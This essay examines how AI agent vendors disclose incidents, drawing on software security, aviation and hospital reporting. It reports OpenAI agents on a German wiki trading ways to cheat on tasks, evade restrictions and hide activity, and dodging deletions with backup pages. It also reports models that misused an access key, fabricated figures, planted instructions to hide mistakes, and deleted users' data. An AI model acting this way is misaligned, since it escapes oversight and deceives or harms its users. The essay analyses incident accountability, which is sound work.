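The charge that Anthropic stayed silent is most convincing for Claude Code's permission rules, which set the commands the agent may run without asking. Issue #30519, opened on 3 March, collects more than 30 reports that these rules don't match commands as users expect. For example, a rule that allows every `git` command doesn't cover two `git` commands joined on one line. According to the list, nobody from Anthropic had replied in the 12 weeks since the issue was opened. The list's figure of nine months of silence counts from older reports, but the list also mentions a September 2025 comment that suggested a workaround.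 Even 12 weeks is a long time for users to wait for a reply about a feature that limits what an agent can do.

Reactions measure how many people want something, which has little to do with how dangerous a failure is. Issue #62437 had been open for two days and had no reactions when the developer made the copy. The user who opened it reported that approving a broad type of command for the rest of a session stopped the `PreToolUse` hook from running on later commands of that type. If so, a hook meant to block destructive commands of that type would not run on them. In another report, a subagent recommended a deletion, the main agent treated the recommendation as permission, and the user lost about 120 GB. A vendor that sorted its issues by reactions would handle the `AGENTS.md` issue before either of these failures.

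#### A fairer measure of responsiveness

A researcher could measure a vendor's responsiveness by taking a random sample of bug reports, excluding feature requests, and recording the time until staff first replied. The sample has to include unanswered reports. Suppose staff answered 40 of 100 reports, with a median wait of three days, and never answered the other 60. Leaving out those 60 would give a median response time of three days, even though most reports never got a reply.

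An issue's status doesn't reliably show whether the bug was fixed, so checking the status is no substitute for reading the issue. Many projects have a bot that closes issues after some weeks without activity, and a count of closed issues doesn't separate these from the ones engineers fixed. One complaint, that Claude Code kept asking for permission after the user had chosen "always allow", is marked closed in the list, although another user's report of much the same problem was still open.

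Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for Codex, Gemini CLI or Cursor, so we can't tell from the list whether Anthropic answers its users more or less often than its competitors do. The list is also out of date, because Claude Code has since gone from version 2.1.150 to at least 2.1.283, and some of the releases in between may have fixed problems that were open in May. Publicity can also matter more than an issue's place in the queue. The head of Claude Code replied to issue #42796 within hours of it reaching Hacker News.

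### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In late May 2026, AI agents began writing on DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. In late August, a group that included Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, drawing on the group's research, in a report that NDTV republished as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

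The wiki's moderator had noticed the pages much earlier and began deleting them in June. The agents responded by creating backup pages. On 19 June, one agent wrote that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", which an alphabetical sweep would reach last.

The researchers had good circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half had given themselves names like "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. But the researchers could read only what the agents had posted. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes their view that the agents' reasoning text would probably give much more evidence of their motives and strategy.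 OpenAI may have that text, along with the tasks and system prompts that an investigator would need.

#### What OpenAI knew

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks before the story and kept it quiet. At the time, executives were dealing with the aftermath of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

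OpenAI denied part of this. "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," a spokesperson told Reuters. The spokesperson also said the company couldn't respond properly to a report it had not been allowed to read in advance. The spokesperson added that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the report on that incident.

The denial covers the lawyers and leaves open whether the company had known about the activity. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's later explanation that it didn't disclose the activity because it didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Having reasons for not disclosing the activity suggests that OpenAI had known about it. The dispute about the lawyers is harder to settle because four unnamed people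 contradict a spokesperson and no documents are public.

The company's first reason depends on whether this was a security incident, which is disputed. The agents also tried to tamper with the site, which Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called a hacking attempt. OpenAI disagreed. Under the second reason, a vendor would report only the first case of each kind, so the public couldn't tell whether a behaviour had occurred twice or 2,000 times.

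OpenAI confirmed its role in a post on X the day after the story. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the industry lacks "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* quotes another part of the post, where the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

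By Manifold's measure, about 14 weeks passed between the first edits and their disclosure by outsiders, who found the messages because the agents had written them on a public website. If the agents had used a private server, the public would probably still not know. According to CNA, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software packages, only after others had reported it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months late.

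### The framework OpenAI adopted

On 16 September OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment, together with the six reports. Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

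| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party | No fixed timetable |

The targets are ambitious, though how ambitious depends on whether the count of days starts when an employee flags a case or when the team assigns it to a track. A vendor that met them would be faster than the median company in Manifold's ledger, since 12 business days are about 16 calendar days. OpenAI has accepted that it should publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It used to save up several cases and publish them together.

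The weakness of the third track is that it has no deadline, though it covers the incidents most likely to have harmed somebody outside the company. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the track is meant particularly for cases involving third parties, and that OpenAI would have placed the Hugging Face breach there. Some of these cases need more time, but OpenAI could still publish a short notice within 12 days saying that an investigation had begun, and add the cause later.

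The framework might not have forced OpenAI to disclose the wiki activity either. It covers behaviour short of a security breach, which addresses the company's first reason for not disclosing. But it doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish every odd output, and its teams can still decide, under the four questions they consider, that a case resembles an earlier one. A third party owned the wiki, so the case might also have gone to the track without a deadline. OpenAI seems to recognise that the criteria are loose. According to The Indian Express, it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

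#### How long the six reports took

OpenAI gave the date on which it discovered each case, so outsiders can calculate the delays. For four of the six they were:

| What the model did | Discovered | Days until publication |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its task | 9 August | 38 |
| Inserted instructions to hide its mistakes from the user | 9 July | 69 |
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then made up the figures it had failed to find | 25 May | 114 |
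| Uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |

All four took longer than both Manifold's median of 20 days from discovery and the new target of 12 business days, though OpenAI had no such target when it found them.

The file upload also shows how long a case can go unnoticed. Someone had asked an unreleased model for the names and identifiers of large lakes. The model worked out the answer with a program, but it also needed a web page to cite, so it put its own file online and cited that. The Indian Express dates what appears to be the same event to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice the upload and nearly four more to report it. New publication targets would shorten only the reporting delay.

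A summary can add instructions as well as lose them. In two of the cases, the models wrote the added instructions themselves. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries in the August case. In one, which CNA quotes, the model wrote that the agent did "not answer to corporations or governments". An outside investigator who finds that an agent disobeyed its user should therefore check the summary for instructions the user never gave.

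OpenAI warns that the six reports don't cover every known case or fairly represent how severe cases can be. Readers can't tell how many cases the company considered and withheld. It could publish that number, with a rough reason for each decision, without revealing anything about the cases.

### Why vendors wait

Vendors have reasonable grounds for some delay, most commonly that they haven't finished investigating. A vendor that names the wrong cause too early may lead its users to fix the wrong thing. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but he also thought that a company should have time to understand the incident and repair its weaknesses. An unfinished investigation is a good reason to withhold the cause until the vendor knows it, but the date, the version and the observed damage are usually clear much sooner.

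Publishing too early can also endanger others, because a report on an agent that broke into a company through an unfixed flaw could lead attackers to that flaw. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, suggested that a vendor may need to warn the people who use the software before it tells everyone else. Security researchers have long handled flaws this way, usually with a deadline. The argument applies less well to the wiki, where anyone could already read the agents' advice on evading restrictions. The wiki's moderator had been deleting pages since June without an explanation from OpenAI.

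Privacy is the best reason for withholding session logs, but it doesn't explain most of what is missing from Manifold's ledger. A model's name and version reveal nothing about a customer, yet only seven of the 59 disclosures gave them in full. When OpenAI's agents misbehave in the company's own tests, there may be no customer privacy to protect.

Vendors also worry about noise. In two weeks of May, users opened 195 issues about Cowork, a new mode of Anthropic's desktop app. Few people would read 195 separate incident reports, and a serious one could get lost among them. The vendor could publish fewer reports, or it could group them and give the number in each group. Grouping would preserve the frequency information that selective disclosure removes.

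A vendor may also delay disclosure to protect itself, since an incident can lower sales, attract lawsuits or upset investors. Financial Express suggests that OpenAI adopted its framework partly with its delayed stock market listing in mind. Outsiders can't tell this kind of delay from one caused by a careful investigation. A fixed deadline helps because it applies whatever the reason for the delay.

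Vendors could bind one another to such deadlines. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain security incidents involving agents and preserve detailed records of what went wrong. Preserving records could be as useful as disclosing incidents, since some agents' logs disappear after 24 hours or 30 days. However, a company that expects embarrassing incidents could choose not to join.

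### What the law requires

The law can require vendors to report incidents rather than leave the choice to them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems partly by who receives the reports, how the duty to report is enforced and what happens afterwards. The new laws enforce reporting more strictly than OpenAI's framework does, but the reports go to officials, and the public sees little or nothing of them.

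| Rule | What triggers a report | When it is due | What the public sees |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death or other serious harm | Two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 |
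| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A yearly report from a new state office |
| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | Six or 12 business days, or no deadline | The report itself |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the wiki activity doesn't fit well under either security breaches or serious harm. Thousands of unwanted posts on a quiet website are hardly serious harm, and they count as a security breach only if one agrees with Olejnik that the agents were trying to hack the site. The vendor makes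 that judgement first, and if it decides there was no breach, the authorities may never hear of the case. The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Most coding agents would not fall under them.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

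This last provision comes closest to covering the wiki case, because the agents discussed how to avoid detection and nobody had set up a test to make them do so. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that cheating on research tasks doesn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. If it did report the case, the state would keep the report confidential and include it only in an anonymized yearly summary.

None of these laws would have made much difference to the other failures described so far. The Replit deletion injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. The Claude Code regression made an agent perform worse, which no rule treats as an incident. All three laws also apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models, so a company like Replit, which built a harness around Anthropic's models, would not have to report even a much larger loss.

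OpenAI separates its legal duties from its voluntary reports. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific regulatory obligations, and the document includes a section on investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them outside the company. OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. US agencies defined "control incident" in October 2026, but the definition alone doesn't require vendors to report one.

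Confidential reports to a regulator can still do some good. A vendor that has to report an incident within days must investigate it promptly, and a regulator that receives similar reports from several companies can warn the rest. But a developer whose agent has just deleted a folder can't search the regulator's files for the same failure, and another vendor can't build a test from a yearly total of incidents. For failures on the scale of a deleted folder, the public still depends on what vendors choose to publish and what users record themselves.

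## What incident reporting achieved in software security, aviation and medicine

Agent incident logs are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on releases, but other fields have collected failure reports for decades. The closest comparison is software security, where researchers have measured how quickly vendors respond once a flaw becomes public.

### Disclosure and the speed of patches

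A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is an update that removes it. Someone who finds a vulnerability can tell only the vendor or publish it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether publication makes vendors patch sooner. It combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors and coordinates the response.

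They estimated the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already done so. This approach suits the data because some flaws started out private and became public before the vendor had a patch, and others still had no patch when the study ended. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), puts the increase at 137%, a factor of 2.37, and estimates that instant disclosure brings the patch forward by almost 29 days.

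For example, suppose an unpatched flaw has a 2% chance of being patched on any given day. Half of such flaws would be patched within about 34 days. Increasing the daily chance by a factor of 2.37, to 4.7%, would shorten that to about 14 days.

This is the best evidence in any of the three fields that publication changes what suppliers do, but the flaws were not chosen for publication at random. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the study's data, which it dates to 2001–2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blog's explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors patch those first. The benefit of disclosure therefore appears only after adjusting for differences between the flaws, and its estimated size depends on whether the adjustment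 covers all the relevant ones.

The blog's own adjusted estimate of the effect is much smaller, at 35%, but it isn't a reliable correction. The model fits the data poorly, and if the blog labels its main variable correctly, the result means that private reports get faster patches, the opposite of the blog's conclusion.

Publicity gives software vendors a financial reason to fix vulnerabilities quickly. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a vulnerability became public, and by more if no patch was available. The pressure on an agent's vendor is probably weaker, because a failure such as a deleted folder would seldom make the financial news.

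Besides the effect of publicity, Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had handled. They suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and that vendors found its analysis valuable. CERT/CC may also have picked the more urgent cases, but the result fits the idea that reports are more effective when a competent intermediary has checked them and knows whom to contact.

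### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives vendors a date after which it will publish what it found. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors set the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's account of its policy (Project Zero, 2019, with figures up to July 2025).

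By then the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. That figure includes fixes made during a 14-day grace period, which vendors could get from February 2015. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the grace period.

These figures show that vendors can usually meet a deadline, but not how much the deadline sped them up, because the team has no comparable figures from before the deadline. The team mentions one vendor whose response became 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled how often it shipped security updates. Both cases are encouraging, but the team chose which examples to report, and the vendors may have improved for other reasons.

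#### Announcing a report before the details

In July 2025 the team began a trial of early public notices. About a week after it reports a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the trial is mainly for companies that build on someone else's product. A chip maker may have a fix for its driver months before phone makers put it into their phones, and phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for the fix.

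In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security writer Bruce Schneier has "mixed feelings" about the change. He welcomes the pressure on vendors but worries that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless alarm. He also points out that Google gains when its competitors' products look unsafe.

The notices let outsiders check how quickly vendors fix vulnerabilities. Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page lists 57 vulnerabilities from 2026 that vendors had fixed by 3 November, after a median of 42 days. That median leaves out reports still open, so the 46 reports whose 90-day deadline had passed give a fairer measure. Vendors had fixed 37 of these (80%) on time and three more within 101 days, but had not fixed the other six. The median for all 46, including the unfixed six, is about 70 days.

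Five of the six overdue reports concern Android or Google's own Pixel phones. Two of them had been open for 231 days, since 17 March. Google evidently applies its rules to its own products too, but a deadline doesn't guarantee that a fix will be finished on time, even within the company that set it.

A vendor can close a report long before its customers receive the fix. The page also has a column for the first known date on which a user's device received the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57.

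#### From 90 days to 30

On 13 November 2026 the team replaced its policy with a stricter one. Under the old rules, it published details 30 days after a fix if the vendor had met the deadline, so that users had time to install the update. Now it publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. This 90-day period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 83, the team now publishes the details on day 90 instead of day 113, which leaves users a week to update instead of 30 days.

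Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives AI as the reason. Attackers can use language models to find the same flaws sooner and to work out which flaw a patch fixes. With these models, the team itself now finds several vulnerabilities a week in some products, up from a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

### The cost of publishing before a patch exists

Publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look when users may have no way to protect themselves. Project Zero long argued that this did little harm. Its reports usually described one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and building a working attack from it took skill and money. Anyone with enough of both could probably have found another flaw. The patch also tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

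Part of that argument is now out of date. If a language model can do much of the work of building an attack, a published flaw is useful to less skilled attackers too. The case for deadlines now depends more on how likely attackers are to find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. That is hard to measure, and Silvanovich accepts that holding details back still helps somewhat in the short term, which is why the deadline falls in stages.

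Vendors also objected that they might fix flaws with a deadline before worse flaws that had none, and that they might stop trying if a deadline were impossible to meet. Unpaid maintainers have more reason to give up than large companies do. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects some to "burn out and give up". It also reports that Anthropic is shortening its deadline for vendors from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

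A vendor can avoid this problem by publishing only after a fix, as Google plans to do with its bug bounty reports. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to release every report that is submitted from December 2026 onward and earns at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. Other researchers can learn from these reports, but the policy puts no pressure on Google to fix flaws, because unfixed ones remain private.

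For agents, this drawback applies mainly to publishing the text of attacks. A registry could withhold that text until a deadline and immediately publish accidental failures, such as the restarted shell.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation instead keeps the people who report problems anonymous and has a neutral body analyze their reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

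The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, began running the system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports, and most describe events in which nobody was hurt.

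In return, reporters get limited protection. The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have no violation on record from the past five years and be able to prove that they filed a report within ten days. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a strong reason to report it to NASA promptly.

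NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports and can phone the reporter to fill gaps. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and keep no copy of it. They remove the names of people and companies and make dates less precise before a report enters the public database.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, the analysts alert whoever can correct it, which may be an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office, but NASA can't order a change. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which lets crews read about other people's mistakes.

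#### Why the counts are not rates

NASA warns users of the database that its counts can't show how often something happens. Filing is voluntary, and nobody knows what share of events people report. The protection from penalties also skews the sample, because a pilot who fears a suspension is more likely to file than one who saw a hazard but broke no rule. The count gives only a minimum. If the database holds accurate reports of 50 separate events of one kind, at least 50 occurred. Counts in agent registries have the same limits.

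#### Did the reports change practice?

Most of the evidence that NASA's reports changed practice comes from individual cases in which the recipient of an alert corrected a chart, a sign or a procedure. These cases are convincing about the particular hazard because few steps separate the report from the change, and both are documented.

It is much harder to show that the system prevented accidents. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, but the whole country got the reporting system at once, so there is no comparison group. The FAA also began requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which directly addresses the cause of the TWA crash. Better simulators, collision warnings and crew training followed. Reports probably contributed to some of these improvements, but nobody can say how many accidents they prevented.

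### Hospital reporting

Many hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, and because they did so separately, researchers could study them in more detail. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' notes, and gave no strong evidence that reporting was better. The other 35 looked at what reporting had changed.

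Those studies contain some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after reports, such as how staff handled a drug. They contain little evidence that patients did better as a result, or that hospitals changed the management decisions behind the errors. This doesn't show that reporting has no effect on patients. Serious harm from any one cause is rare, so a single hospital would need years of data to detect an improvement. Many hospitals also introduced reporting as part of a larger safety programme, which makes the effect of reporting hard to isolate.

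The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety either. Staff file more reports when they trust the system more, so a hospital that has become safer may appear more dangerous. Similarly, fewer new records in an agent registry after a release could mean that the agent has improved or that users have stopped reporting failures.

Hospital reporting also misses most of what goes wrong. In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared one English hospital's incident reports with the notes for 1,006 admissions. The two sources together revealed 324 incidents, of which the reporting system held 54, or 17%. The system did worse when patients were harmed, catching six of the 110 admissions in which this happened. Tang and colleagues' search of coding sessions is the nearest equivalent to reading the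 notes, and it too found many failures that the developers probably never reported.

Stavropoulou and colleagues concluded that reporting would work better if hospitals defined clearly what counts as an incident, had clinical teams rather than a central department run the system, and made it part of a wider safety programme. Macrae (2016) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied aviation's enthusiasm for collecting reports but put much less effort into investigating them and acting on the results. If he is right, a registry whose operators judge its success by the number of entries could repeat the mistake.

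### What carries over to agents

The four kinds of report differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one feature with the results.

| Report | Who analyses it | What the public sees | Deadline | Who can require a change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Project Zero report | The researchers who found the flaw, then the vendor | Full details | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Nobody outside the vendor |
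| Report to NASA | NASA's analysts | An account without identities | None for the fix | The FAA, if it acts on an alert |
| Hospital report | Usually the hospital's own staff | Often nothing | Depends on the hospital | The hospital's managers |
| GitHub issue about an agent | The user who files it, and the vendor if it chooses | Everything the user posts | None | Nobody outside the vendor |

#### When is a failure fixed?

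Project Zero can usually send a vendor a program that triggers the flaw every time, and the vendor can show that its patch stops the program. An agent, by contrast, may fail in 6% of runs before a release and 2% after it. People can disagree about whether that counts as fixed, and the vendor has an interest in saying it does. The measured rate may also fall because the failure has changed form, as when a model stops using a phrase that a hook looks for but still leaves the work undone.

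Even for ordinary vulnerabilities, Silvanovich calls the question of whether a bug is fixed "challenging and somewhat unresolved", particularly for code that runs on the vendor's own servers. Under the new policy, publication no longer depends on the answer, which makes it a better model for agents than the old one. A registry could send a record to the vendor, publish it after a fixed number of days, and add the vendor's figures for the failure rate before and after any change, so that readers can decide whether a rate such as 2% is good enough for them.

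Short deadlines suit some agent failures better than others. A vendor can fix a harness bug or revert a system prompt line within days, as Anthropic did with its word limit. If the fix requires new training, 30 days may not be enough. Publication would still warn users, even if the vendor could say little more than that it was working on the problem.

Early notices could also help companies that, like Replit, build on someone else's model. If someone reports to a vendor that its model ignores an instruction not to change anything, every company with a harness around that model would benefit from knowing within a week that the report exists, so that it can search its own logs.

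#### A neutral body with analysts

A GitHub issue reaches the company whose product failed and the public at the same time, without anyone checking it first. If Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code had gone to an analyst who worked the way NASA's do, the analyst would have called to ask when the hook had been installed and which model had produced the January sessions. The answers would have removed much of the doubt about Vanik's figures before the press repeated them.

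Registry staff do part of this work, but they can't recover details their sources left out. A neutral body that received records directly could ask for missing details while the session log still existed. It could also notice when users of three vendors had reported the same failure. Manifold sells security products, as does Kumar's employer, so neither has the independence that made pilots willing to write to NASA.

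Such a body would need experts, and its workload could grow quickly now that agents write reports too. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. NASA's analysts have never had to deal with reporters who can invent a plausible incident in seconds.

#### Protection and identity

NASA's system depends on the FAA waiving a penalty in exchange for a pilot's information. Most users of coding agents have no licence to lose, so they would gain nothing from that exchange. They may still have reasons to keep quiet, such as having given an agent the password to a live database, and removing their names from reports would help. Legal protection would matter more to vendors' employees, who see failures in training and testing that outsiders cannot record. The four people who described disagreements inside OpenAI to Reuters did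 so anonymously.

Anonymizing reports is harder for agents than for aircraft. NASA can leave out the exact date of an event because an airliner's design changes slowly, so the month is usually enough. Agents change so often that an investigator needs the exact time, which makes it easier to work out whose session it was. A registry could keep the time private and publish the full version number instead. This would lose little information unless the vendor had changed something on its servers without changing the version number.

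#### Publicity, analysis, deadlines and authority

Arora and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of publicity alone. They found a large effect, but it was among vendors of ordinary software more than 20 years ago. Their result for CERT/CC suggests that analysis and good contacts may bring a separate benefit. Project Zero's record doesn't show how much is due to its deadline, because its reports are also detailed and come from a team that vendors know. A vendor might ignore the same deadline from a stranger with a poor report.

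Aviation suggests that reports can lead to changes without naming the company involved, provided that experts read them and alert someone with authority. The FAA can ground an aircraft type, but no regulator has similar power over a coding agent that deletes folders, so a neutral body for agents would have to rely on persuasion or the threat of publication. Hospitals have always had the authority to act on their own reports, yet there is still little evidence that patients benefited, which suggests that authority is not enough if nobody has time to investigate.

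A registry with enough records could test the effect of publicity directly. It would send every record to the vendor on the first day, then choose at random whether to publish it after 30 days or 90. An engineer outside the vendor would rerun each reproduction project on every new release. If the failures in the 30-day group disappeared sooner, earlier publication would be the reason, since both groups would have the same analysis and vendors. The registry would have to exempt failures that put users' data at immediate risk, so the result would apply only to milder failures.
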